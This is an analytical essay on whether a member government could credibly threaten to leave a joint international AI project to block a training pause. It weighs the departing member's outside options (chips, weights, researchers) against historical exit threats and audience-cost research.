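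After talks broke down on 30 June 1965, French ministers stopped attending the Council. Their boycott lasted until January 1966 and became known as the empty chair crisis. The other five governments refused to rewrite the treaty, but they met France in Luxembourg and agreed on a short statement, the Luxembourg compromise. Under it, when a majority decision touched a member's "very important interests", the Council would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that discussion must then continue until all agreed. The six governments also recorded in the statement that they disagreed about what to do if no agreement could be reached.

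The five had conceded no formal veto, and the treaty's voting rules remained in force. Even so, for many years governments generally avoided outvoting a member that claimed an important interest. But in May 1982, when Britain invoked the compromise to try to stop an increase in farm prices, a majority outvoted it. The majority would have found it much harder to ignore a right written into the treaty.

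It is less clear that France won this concession by threatening to leave. France had much to lose by leaving altogether, because its farmers stood to gain more than most from the common agricultural policy. The farmers' main organisation opposed de Gaulle in the presidential election of December 1965, and he failed to win in the first round. A threat to leave for good might therefore not have been credible. But France could keep up the boycott for some months, and its absence alone held up decisions that required all six governments.

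The five may also have had their own reasons to accept the practice. In Slapin's model, a state that wants change now may grant the laggard a lasting veto because it expects to need one itself later. Any of the five could imagine being outvoted on a sensitive matter. If this was part of why they accepted the compromise, fear of a French exit explains less of the outcome.

The French method would also suit a member that wanted to stop an AI project better than one that wanted to keep it running, because a boycott holds up joint decisions. If the project needed every member's approval to resume training, a boycott by a member that opposed the pause would only prolong it. Boycotting would help that member only if the pause itself needed its cooperation, for instance because members had to renew it every month by unanimous vote. Otherwise it would have to threaten something else, such as taking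 its computers and researchers away and training models elsewhere.

### Intelsat and the missing European satellites

In the early 1960s, the United States decided to build a global satellite system, Intelsat, with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments first considered threatening to set up a rival. They gave up the idea because they lacked the technology, and instead sought the best terms they could get from Washington.

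The Europeans' absence would still have hurt the American project. Most of the relevant telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and a global network needed ground stations in other countries. Their threat to stay out might have been effective if anyone had believed it, but it failed the credibility condition because they had no attractive alternative to joining.

The agreements of 1964 reflected this weakness. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent,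 so after 60 days the United States could pass these decisions with their votes even if all the European members were opposed.

The Europeans did obtain one important promise, that the 1964 agreements would be temporary and the United States would have to convene a conference to replace them. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system. Management passed from COMSAT, the American company that had run Intelsat, to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the temporary agreements had ruled out.

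When the Europeans won the 40 per cent cap, they could not easily have left Intelsat for a system of their own, so their success is hard to explain simply by a better outside option. Europe's rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, and it made its last flight in November 1971, three months after the new agreements opened for signature. When France and Germany had a communications satellite ready in 1974, they had to launch it on an American rocket. Forethought dates serious competition from regional systems to the 1980s.

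The expectation that Europe would later have a better outside option probably mattered more. In 1964 both sides assumed that the American lead would shrink and that Europe would then bargain from a stronger position. The United States wanted speed and control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and in exchange it accepted less influence later. The outside option is therefore part of the explanation, but it worked through a promise that the Europeans secured before they had the option.

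The procedure for the later talks provides another explanation for the fall in the American share to 40 per cent. The 1964 agreements had committed the parties to letting all of them contribute to policy, and at the final conference in 1971 a two-thirds majority could amend any part of the text still in dispute. The drafters had also built on a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. These opportunities to influence and vote on the text could have reduced the American share even if nobody had threatened to leave. It is hard to tell from Forethought's account how much each factor contributed, but nothing in it suggests that a new threat to leave was decisive.

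The bargaining positions would differ in an AI project. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies far more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan's TSMC and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. That dependence increases the harm an ally could do by leaving, but it doesn't by itself give the ally anything better to join or build. The Dutch government could badly damage a joint project by withholding ASML's machines and still be worse off outside it than during a twelve-month pause.

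## What a departing government could take home and rebuild

People who worry about exit threats assume that the dissenting member has a worthwhile outside option. The most ambitious option is a defecting programme, the national AI programme that a departing member starts or restarts. A government that left to escape a twelve-month pause would want to be training competitive models well before the pause ended, because otherwise it could have stayed and waited. At current build times, only a member with large data centres on its own territory could count on doing so. Other members could save some time by taking home methods, data and staff, but they would be short of chips.

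### Chips and data centres

A departing member would start with the computers on its own soil. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. Forethought proposes spreading the joint project's data centres more evenly, with half outside the United States, divided among the other eight founders at an average of just over 6 per cent each. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches, so a member that left might be unable to turn on the machines it held.

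Germany, for example, is a medium-sized host and a founder in Forethought's plan. It already has Jupiter, a public supercomputer with 24,000 graphics processors. Suppose the German government could take over the whole machine, which the European Union partly paid for. If each processor sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, Jupiter could carry out 5.8 × 10^24 operations in about a week. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used that many to train Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest freely downloadable models of early 2026. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would take Jupiter about 80 days. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit that Forethought would set for work outside the project, would take more than three years.

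Those times cover a single successful run. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and Germany would have to run its experiments on the same machine. It could probably have a respectable national model within a year but could not keep up with a project whose runs went far beyond 10^27 operations.

A member that wanted more capacity would have to build it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four months, which matches the time that Elon Musk's company xAI claims for Colossus, its first site in Memphis. In *Our gigafactory*, xAI says that it had been told to expect 24 months,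 and that it doubled the site to 200,000 processors in another 92 days.

A government should not plan on four months, though. xAI already had a building for Colossus, a former Electrolux factory, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The site is also only 300 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, well short of a gigawatt. xAI's next Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months on comparable projects. For a full gigawatt, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Even a government with a finished hall would have to wait for cooling, racks and networking, which Epoch AI assumes usually takes 150 days after the roof is finished.

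The government would also need chips for the hall, and very few companies could supply them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about a treaty to halt frontier development worldwide, which a party could also leave. Scher and colleagues worry less about the chips a withdrawing country already has, which last only a few years, than about chip factories, which could supply it for many years.

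China's experience suggests how hard it is to do without the leading suppliers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own chips. In November 2026 it had an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Canada or the Netherlands left the project, it would have far less industry to draw on than China does.

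The computing capacity that a departing government would need to match is also growing. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and the government took two years to match today's record, the new record would be almost eleven times higher. A pause in training might not slow this growth, because the remaining members could keep building data centres during it.

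### Model weights and the open alternative

Weights would save a departing member the most time, because a member with enough chips could run the model the same day. They would also keep their value during a pause, since the project would not be training anything better. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founding member one part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so a founder that left could not read the part it held.

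A member that hosted the machines running the model might still be able to copy it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights unless a government helps them. A joint project would have that help, but one of the governments providing it might also be the one trying to steal the weights.

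A member that got nothing from the project could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

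This method favors open models, because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Some other measurements also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings from autumn 2026 that put the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities and about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

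In July, however, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. Given all the evidence, four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag.

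Even with an eight-month lag, open models would leave a departing member much better off than starting from nothing. It could use them to offer AI services at home from the first day. It could also adapt one to its own needs with further training, which takes far less computing than training from scratch, and use the result to write code and produce data for a successor. The project's kill switches and encryption would not prevent this. If open developers kept working through the pause, their models would also get closer to the project's own.

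Membership adds nothing to this advantage, however, because a country that never joined could download the same models. The supply is also not guaranteed. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama models forbids most military uses, and they expect security agencies to press developers not to release the most capable models. A successful joint project might reduce the supply further, because Forethought's limit on outside training would also restrict open developers while the project's own training runs grew. Epoch's four-month figure reflects competition between today's companies, and the gap between a successful project and the best open model would probably be larger.

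### Training methods and data

A departing government's knowledge of the project's training methods would depend on how much the members shared. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contractor's staff would then know the methods, while some member governments might know very little. Abecassis and colleagues expect more sharing, with partners regularly circulating research findings and rules covering the industrial secrets they develop together. Such secrets matter more than patents in AI because leading companies avoid revealing how they train their models. Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, but Forethought suggests that an AI project could share only some of its own.

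Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year as methods improved. At that rate, a member that left with a year of the project's secret improvements could manage with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need. If it had a tenth of the project's chips, it would need slightly more than two years of such improvements to make up the difference, and few members would be likely to know that much.

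Outsiders can also work out many secrets. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. A departing member would not need those months to work out the methods, but it would still have to run its own experiments and then a training run of perhaps three months. Epoch doubts that copying methods is enough to make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

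Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, might help more. A member could collect those answers before it left. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a set from an American mathematics competition. Trained on R1's answers, a model from another family with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 per cent. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several times over, but not tenfold.

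The experience of Chinese developers suggests how far a government could get with good methods but few chips. Their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. They have stayed fairly close with much less computing, partly by learning from the leaders. A defecting programme could do the same until it caught up with the paused project. It would then have nobody to copy and would have to find the next advance with whatever chips it had.

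Data would be easier to take. Most of the data developers use is already public, as Abecassis and colleagues note, and the expensive part is material that experts have labelled or annotated. A departing member could keep its own contribution and might have copies of everyone else's. It would have to commission the rest again, but could do so while it waited for chips.

### Researchers and tacit knowledge

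Some of the knowledge needed to rebuild the project is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the job and cannot easily write it down. An engineer may know from experience which odd results in the middle of a training run are harmless and which mean the run is failing. A government that wanted this knowledge would have to get the people who have it.

Few people have the skills to develop frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. They based the first figure on the 2,708 named contributors to six prominent models, with an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. These are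 informal estimates, but if they are roughly right, the departure of a few dozen people could matter both to the project and to a rival they joined.

A government could recall officials it had sent to the project, but it would have less power over citizens who worked for an American contractor. Forethought suggests that governments could threaten to ban their citizens from American AI projects, but someone with a well-paid job and a family in California might prefer to stay. Abecassis and colleagues emphasise that a large share of top researchers have ties to other countries. That share includes people who left those countries long ago, which makes it weaker evidence that researchers would return. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with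 $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Money can overcome some of this. Abecassis and colleagues cited Meta as a company that had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta then hired many of them, and in April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch's index, compared with just under 158 for the best model at the time. A rich government might assemble a strong team about as quickly, but Meta already had the chips, and good researchers are reluctant to join a laboratory where they would wait two years for a computer.

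### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain once had to rebuild a joint project at home after losing access to it. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it merged its atomic bomb research into the American Manhattan Project, and about two dozen of its scientists went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The McMahon Act of August 1946 ended most of this cooperation. It classed information about manufacturing atomic weapons and producing the material for them as "restricted data". This information was secret even from Britain, which had helped to produce it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided otherwise.

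British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work. Construction of two reactors to make plutonium began at Windscale in north-west England later that year, and the first started up in October 1950. The site produced its first plutonium in early 1952, and Britain tested a bomb off Western Australia on 3 October, nearly six years after the decision and just over six years after the US McMahon Act.

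The Manhattan Project had taken less than three years, from August 1942 to July 1945, and its scientists had started without knowing whether a bomb would work. Britain knew a bomb would work and employed people who had helped build the first ones, but still took about twice as long. Penney's team could work on the design while the reactors were being built, but they could not test a bomb until Windscale had produced enough plutonium.

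The need to build plants only partly explains Britain's delay. The Americans had let British scientists see much more of the weapon design than of the plutonium factories, so Britain also had to work out parts of the production process itself. It was short of money and materials after the war, too. But the order of events suggests that a lack of experienced people was not the main constraint. A departing member of an AI project might likewise have a capable team waiting for a data centre. The wait would probably be shorter, since companies have built data centres in one to four years and much of the equipment is sold commercially.

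Britain didn't choose to leave, so its case offers little evidence about threats, but it does offer some about supply-chain leverage. Britain had a claim to half of the scarce uranium ore that the two countries bought from the Belgian Congo, and the Americans wanted more of it. In January 1948 Britain gave up its share for two years, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return it received American technical information in a limited number of areas, but not a bomb.

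### Khan and the Urenco designs

Pakistan acquired the know-how of a joint project without ever belonging to it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company Urenco under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he helped translate secret German centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and the following year he took charge of an enrichment laboratory there.

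The laboratory enriched its first small quantity of uranium in 1978, a little over two years after his return. Pakistan probably first made weapons-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s. It did not test a bomb until May 1998, but it did so in response to Indian tests earlier that month, so the date is a poor guide to its technical progress.

The designs saved Pakistan years of research on how to build a centrifuge. Obtaining parts for thousands of them and keeping the machines running still took most of the time. The list of suppliers was as useful for this as the designs. European firms sold Pakistan hardened steel tubes, electrical equipment and other components when export controls were much better at stopping complete centrifuges than parts. A government that left a joint AI project would also know what to buy, but it would have far fewer sellers to approach. Governments that controlled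 the output of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could refuse it supplies much more easily than European governments could watch every maker of steel tubes.

Pakistan still had to build the machine described in Khan's drawings, whereas stolen weights would be a finished product that needs only chips to run on. Khan had access to the designs a year before he left. A government thinking of leaving an AI project could similarly start collecting what it needed long before it announced anything.

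### Three kinds of dissenter

The value of an outside option depends on the kind of member leaving. The table compares three founders in Forethought's plan, on the assumption that Canada would contribute mainly money and researchers.

| | Hosts most of the computing (United States) | Controls a bottleneck (Netherlands) | Contributes mainly money and staff (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has when it leaves | Half of the project's data centres and probably the contractor | A small share of the data centres and machines that every advanced chipmaker needs | A small share of the data centres, a budget and some returning staff |
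| What it lacks | Secure supplies of new chips and chipmaking machines | Chip designs, advanced chip factories and large data centres | Chips, and any power to make others sell them |
| Likely time before it can train at the frontier | Weeks if it has the weights and can run its machines; months if it must train again | One to 3.6 years for a gigawatt site, if it can get the chips | The same, with less chance of getting the chips |

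The first premise clearly holds for the United States. It could resume training during a twelve-month pause, perhaps within weeks, and the contractor's engineers would probably still be in their jobs. Later, as its chips aged, it would need replacements that depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. An American administration might reasonably expect to settle the dispute before supply became a problem.

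The Netherlands could do the other members serious harm, but it couldn't turn ASML's machines into a national AI programme within a year, because it would need someone else's chip designs and factories. It would do better to join another programme and offer the machines as its contribution. Forethought mentions a threat to supply China instead. For the Dutch government, the premise therefore depends on whether another country would accept it on good terms, and on how much it would suffer from breaking with its allies.

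Canada would have the hardest time rebuilding. Its best alternative might be to give up frontier training and use open-weight models, or to accept the cheap but restricted access that Forethought's proposal would offer non-members in good standing. Neither would let it train frontier models through the pause, and a pause in deployment could interrupt the restricted access. Leaving would make sense mainly if Canada objected to something besides the pause, such as the annual bill.

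In a partnership without the United States, the gap between hosts and other members could be just as wide. Abecassis and colleagues want only a few core facilities, because researchers work better in large groups and chips perform better close together. If one of those facilities held most of the partnership's chips, its host government would be in a far better position to leave than its partners, even if it had contributed no more than they had.

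## Whether other members would believe the threat

The other members can roughly estimate how well a dissenting member would do outside the project by counting its data centres. They would find it harder to tell how much its ministers dislike the pause, what another country has offered them, or how far they would take a quarrel with their allies. A government that would be worse off outside has reason to hide this, and one that really would leave may have trouble proving it.

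### Threats, warnings and bluffs

Suppose a member announces that it will leave if the others vote for a pause. The best response depends on what it would do in each of two cases:

| Kind of announcement | If the others drop the pause | If the others pause |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat | The member stays | The member leaves |
| Warning | The member leaves | The member leaves |
| Bluff | The member stays | The member stays |

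Giving way can make sense only if the threat is credible. If the member is warning the others that it will leave whatever they decide, they lose both the pause and the member by giving way. If it is bluffing, they give up a pause that it would have stayed through.

In the invented example, D's threat is credible. The same words would be a bluff if leaving were worth only $30 billion to D, less than the $40 billion it gets by staying through the pause. They would be a warning if leaving were worth more to D than even the uninterrupted project.

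Making the threat in public may help the other members tell whether a government is bluffing. If D's government announces on television that it will leave and then stays through the pause, the opposition can accuse it of breaking its word. This is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for making a public threat and backing down. Only bluffing governments suffer it, and they do so whenever the others go ahead with the pause. Some bluffers will therefore keep quiet, and a larger share of the public announcements will come from governments that mean them.

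Public commitment does little to separate threats from warnings, because a government that plans to leave anyway loses nothing by saying so in public. The other members would need a different test, such as asking the member to pay its next two years' contributions in advance in return for dropping the pause. A government already planning to leave would probably refuse.

### Fearon's argument about audience costs

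In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon explains how public threats work in military crises. He models a crisis as a war of attrition between two leaders. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and neither knows for certain how willing the other is to fight. A leader who backs down gives up whatever is in dispute, and that loss is the same at any stage. The leader also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

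Snyder and Borghard (2011) describe two effects of this growing penalty for backing down in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. It reveals how determined a leader is, because a less determined leader would avoid the risk of continuing to escalate. It can also lead someone who at first preferred conceding to prefer fighting. If this happens to only one side, the other concedes. If it happens to both before either learns how determined the other is, they fight.

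The same thing could happen to D. Suppose that leaving is worth $30 billion to D and staying through the pause is worth $40 billion, so its threat starts as a bluff. Suppose also that backing down from a public threat would do its leader political damage equivalent to $15 billion. Once D makes the threat publicly, staying is worth only $25 billion, so the threat is credible and D will leave if the others pause. But the threat is risky, because if the others pause anyway, D ends up with $30 billion instead of the $40 billion it would have had by saying nothing. The leaders of A, B and C might also have promised their voters that no single country would ever stop a safety pause. The project could then break up even though both sides would have preferred to keep it together.

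Fearon expected governments that answer to voters to do better in such contests because they risk more by making threats. No founding member would have much of an advantage over the others in Forethought's plan, because all nine are democracies.

### What voters punish

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz placed experiments inside opinion surveys. In the main one, more than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The United States stayed out of the fighting in both versions, so the comparison isolated the effect of the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people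 who read about the threat, and the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

A 16-point penalty for backing down would make a threat credible only if the leader would lose less by carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. The same comparison matters for a threat to leave an AI project. A prime minister who promised to leave might lose some support by staying, but lose more by leaving if businesses at home then lost access to the project's models.

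It is also unclear what the respondents were punishing. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) argue that when a leader makes an empty threat, people may dislike both the threat of force, which some would have opposed from the start, and the failure to follow through. Comparing an empty threat with staying out combines these two penalties. Kertzer and Brutger separated them experimentally and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the penalties varied considerably by type of voter.

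Voters can punish a leader for threatening to leave or for failing to follow through, but only the second penalty gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat. If voters dislike the threat itself, the leader has already lost their support and can't win it back by leaving. A government whose supporters value the joint project might therefore lose a lot of support by threatening to quit and still find it easy to back down.

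Consistency could even count against leaving. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public which punishes broken threats should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. A government that joined an AI project would probably have told its voters that it would accept safety pauses. If it later threatened to leave over one, it would have to break its word either to those voters or to the other members.

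### Objections from real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have.
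- Voters care more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader's actions match earlier words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public opposed to force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
- Voters who worry about national honour do so whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end of democratic threats don't reason about audience costs as the theory assumes.

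The last objection matters little for a project made up of democracies. The objection about vague threats seems the most relevant, because diplomats could easily leave themselves a way out. A minister might say that a long pause would "raise serious questions about our participation", which commits the government to nothing. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experimental evidence that people punish leaders more for abandoning explicit threats than ambiguous ones. The other members could therefore take a threat more seriously if it named a date and a length of pause.

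Snyder and Borghard acknowledge a difficulty with testing the theory on past crises. If leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid bluffs that might expose them to large ones, so the largest costs may never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard's findings are therefore better evidence that leaders rarely commit themselves publicly to a threat than that they would face no audience costs for backing down from one.

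### From military threats to exit threats

Audience costs are probably smaller when a government threatens to quit an organisation. Nobody's life depends directly on whether Canada stays in a research project, and many voters might not know that it was a member. A leader who backs down can also present almost any concession as a victory. If a government threatened to leave over a twelve-month pause and the other members cut it to eleven, it could say its threat had worked.

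Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) note in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that some leaders talk about withdrawal partly to win favour with voters at home. If a threat to leave is popular, it is weaker evidence that the country would leave, because its leader has a reason to make the threat even if the country would stay.

The audience that matters most for an AI project may be smaller than the electorate. National AI companies, the defence ministry and members of parliament who had approved billions for the project would all follow a dispute closely. They could punish a leader for backing down, but they might disagree about whether the threat should be carried out. A company hoping for contracts from a national programme after the state left would want it carried out, while one that relied on the joint project's models would be relieved to see it dropped.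 The survey experiments cannot establish how such groups would behave, because the participants were members of the public answering questions about wars.

### How often governments carry out exit threats

Past exits from international organisations are more direct evidence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 198 countries and 534 organisations and found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year, and the rest were suspensions by the other members. The rate of withdrawal has not risen recently. Writing for Good Authority, they estimate that two-thirds of the withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change.

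By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. Some of these governments were bluffing, but others stayed because they got what they wanted, so the other members cannot safely ignore nine threats in ten. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. This counts as a threat that was not carried out, but the United States might well have left if the other members had refused.

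The members of an AI project would need to know how often governments leave after a refusal, and the published share of threats that end in withdrawal does not show this. If ten of 100 threats ended in withdrawal and the other members refused every time, the chance of an exit after a refusal would be 10 per cent. If they gave way 80 times and refused 20 times, and all ten withdrawals followed refusals, the chance would be 50 per cent.

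*Between Crisis and Revival* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025) reports more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 exits. Dividing 50 by 120 gives about 42 per cent, but this is not the probability that a government will carry out a threat, even though it seems higher than the earlier count suggests. Some of the 50 exits may not have followed a threat. If 20 did not, only 30 of the 120 threats led to an exit, or 25 per cent. Governments also make private threats that researchers never hear about. If there were another 120 of those and none led to an exit, the figure would fall to 12.5 per cent. A government may also threaten several times before it leaves once. Like the 90 per cent figure, this count doesn't separate threats that the other members refused from threats that succeeded.

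The record is more useful for judging which governments are likely to mean the threat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from other members' and when they are losing power. A declining state expects its bargaining position to worsen, so it has reason to act now, while a rising one can wait. In an AI project, a member whose share of the world's chips was shrinking might be more willing to leave than one due to open its first large data centre the next year. The dissenting member would already differ from the others on the pause, though perhaps on nothing else.

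The United States' record gives other members reason both to believe and to doubt a threat to leave. In January 2026, President Trump announced its withdrawal from 66 international bodies, six of them formal intergovernmental organisations. The country had previously left 18 such organisations, never more than two in one year. But it stayed in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence, and it would have even more influence in Forethought's project as the majority shareholder. Trump had also threatened to leave NATO in 2018. The allies apparently took the threat seriously, since they responded by speeding up planned increases in military spending, but it is unclear whether he would have carried it out.

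### The price of leaving

A threat to leave is easier to believe if the member would lose little by leaving. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) associates withdrawal with worse ratings of political risk and lower investor confidence. Countries that leave also have a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states become less likely to sign treaties with them. The paper tested for material losses in economic organisations and found them limited on average.

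Those limited losses partly reflect which governments choose to leave. A state that would suffer badly outside an organisation will usually stay in it, so the average comes from states that had less to lose. A member that depended on the joint project for its most capable models could expect to lose more.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured the effect on later treaties in more detail. Among 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, he identified 222 occasions on which one state was the first to leave a treaty while others remained. He compared the treaty's members with similar non-members before and after each exit. Over the next seven years, the members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties to which the departing state already belonged, relative to the non-members. The roughly 25 members of an average treaty would normally have made 368 such ratifications between them in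 that time, but made about 339 after an exit.

A loss of 29 ratifications seems unlikely to stop a government that cares strongly about AI. But Schmidt found larger effects when a major power left, when the treaty had many members and when it was the charter of an international organisation. After exits from economic and security treaties, the damage also spread to other subjects. A large member's exit from a joint AI project would have several of these features, so the diplomatic damage would probably be above average. However, leaving can be temporary, which reduces the damage. About half of the states that withdraw eventually return, and the United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

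### France leaves NATO's military arrangements

In March 1966, two months after ending its boycott of the European Communities, France carried out a different threat when President de Gaulle announced that it would withdraw from the arrangements under which allied forces operated on French soil. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. The American defence secretary put the cost of leaving France at $175 million to $275 million.

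Schmidt's account shows that the allies had good reason to believe de Gaulle. In February 1958, before he returned to power, he said he would quit NATO if he governed France. That September he proposed that three powers should direct the alliance. The following year he took France's Mediterranean fleet out of NATO and refused to let the alliance station nuclear weapons in France. By the summer of 1965 the other members were preparing for a French exit. His actions over seven years were probably better evidence of his intentions than any single speech.

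It is less clear whether a concession could have kept France in. After the announcement, the American ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, concluded that de Gaulle's proposals for reform had been a ruse and that he had never negotiated in good faith. If Bohlen was right, the allies had received a long warning of France's departure, and giving it a larger role would have gained them nothing. But Bohlen was angry when he wrote this, and the allies never tested his view by accepting the proposal.

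President Johnson ordered American officials to be polite and avoid reprisals, but some still pressed West Germany to set terms for French troops there that France would not accept. NATO members also joined fewer treaties with France than before, relative to other countries. This lasted until about de Gaulle's death in 1970, and cooperation had recovered by 1972. Many officials had blamed de Gaulle personally and expected France to come back once he was gone.

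France also kept its seat in the alliance, and American forces in West Germany still stood between it and the Soviet army. It could leave the part it disliked and keep much of the benefit, which probably made its threat more believable than a threat to abandon the common agricultural policy would have been. A member of an AI project might similarly withdraw its data centres from joint control while keeping its vote and its access to the models. If the treaty allowed this, the other members would have more reason to take its threats seriously.

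### Britain's renegotiation of 2013–2016

David Cameron, Britain's prime minister, made an exit threat believable by letting voters decide. In January 2013 he promised to renegotiate Britain's terms in the European Union and then hold a referendum on membership by the end of 2017, if his party won the next election. He said he wanted to stay in a reformed Union, so other governments had reason to doubt that he would choose to leave. His preference mattered less after he won the election in May 2015 and Parliament passed a law requiring the referendum.

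That November, Cameron asked for changes in four areas. His most contentious request was that workers from other member states wait four years before receiving in-work benefits. The February 2016 deal gave him part of this. Britain would be able to restrict those benefits for newly arrived workers under a seven-year mechanism, with the restrictions easing during each worker's first four years. EU leaders also agreed that Britain need not take part in further political integration and could adjust child benefit for children living abroad to reflect conditions there. EU citizens kept the right to come and work in Britain.

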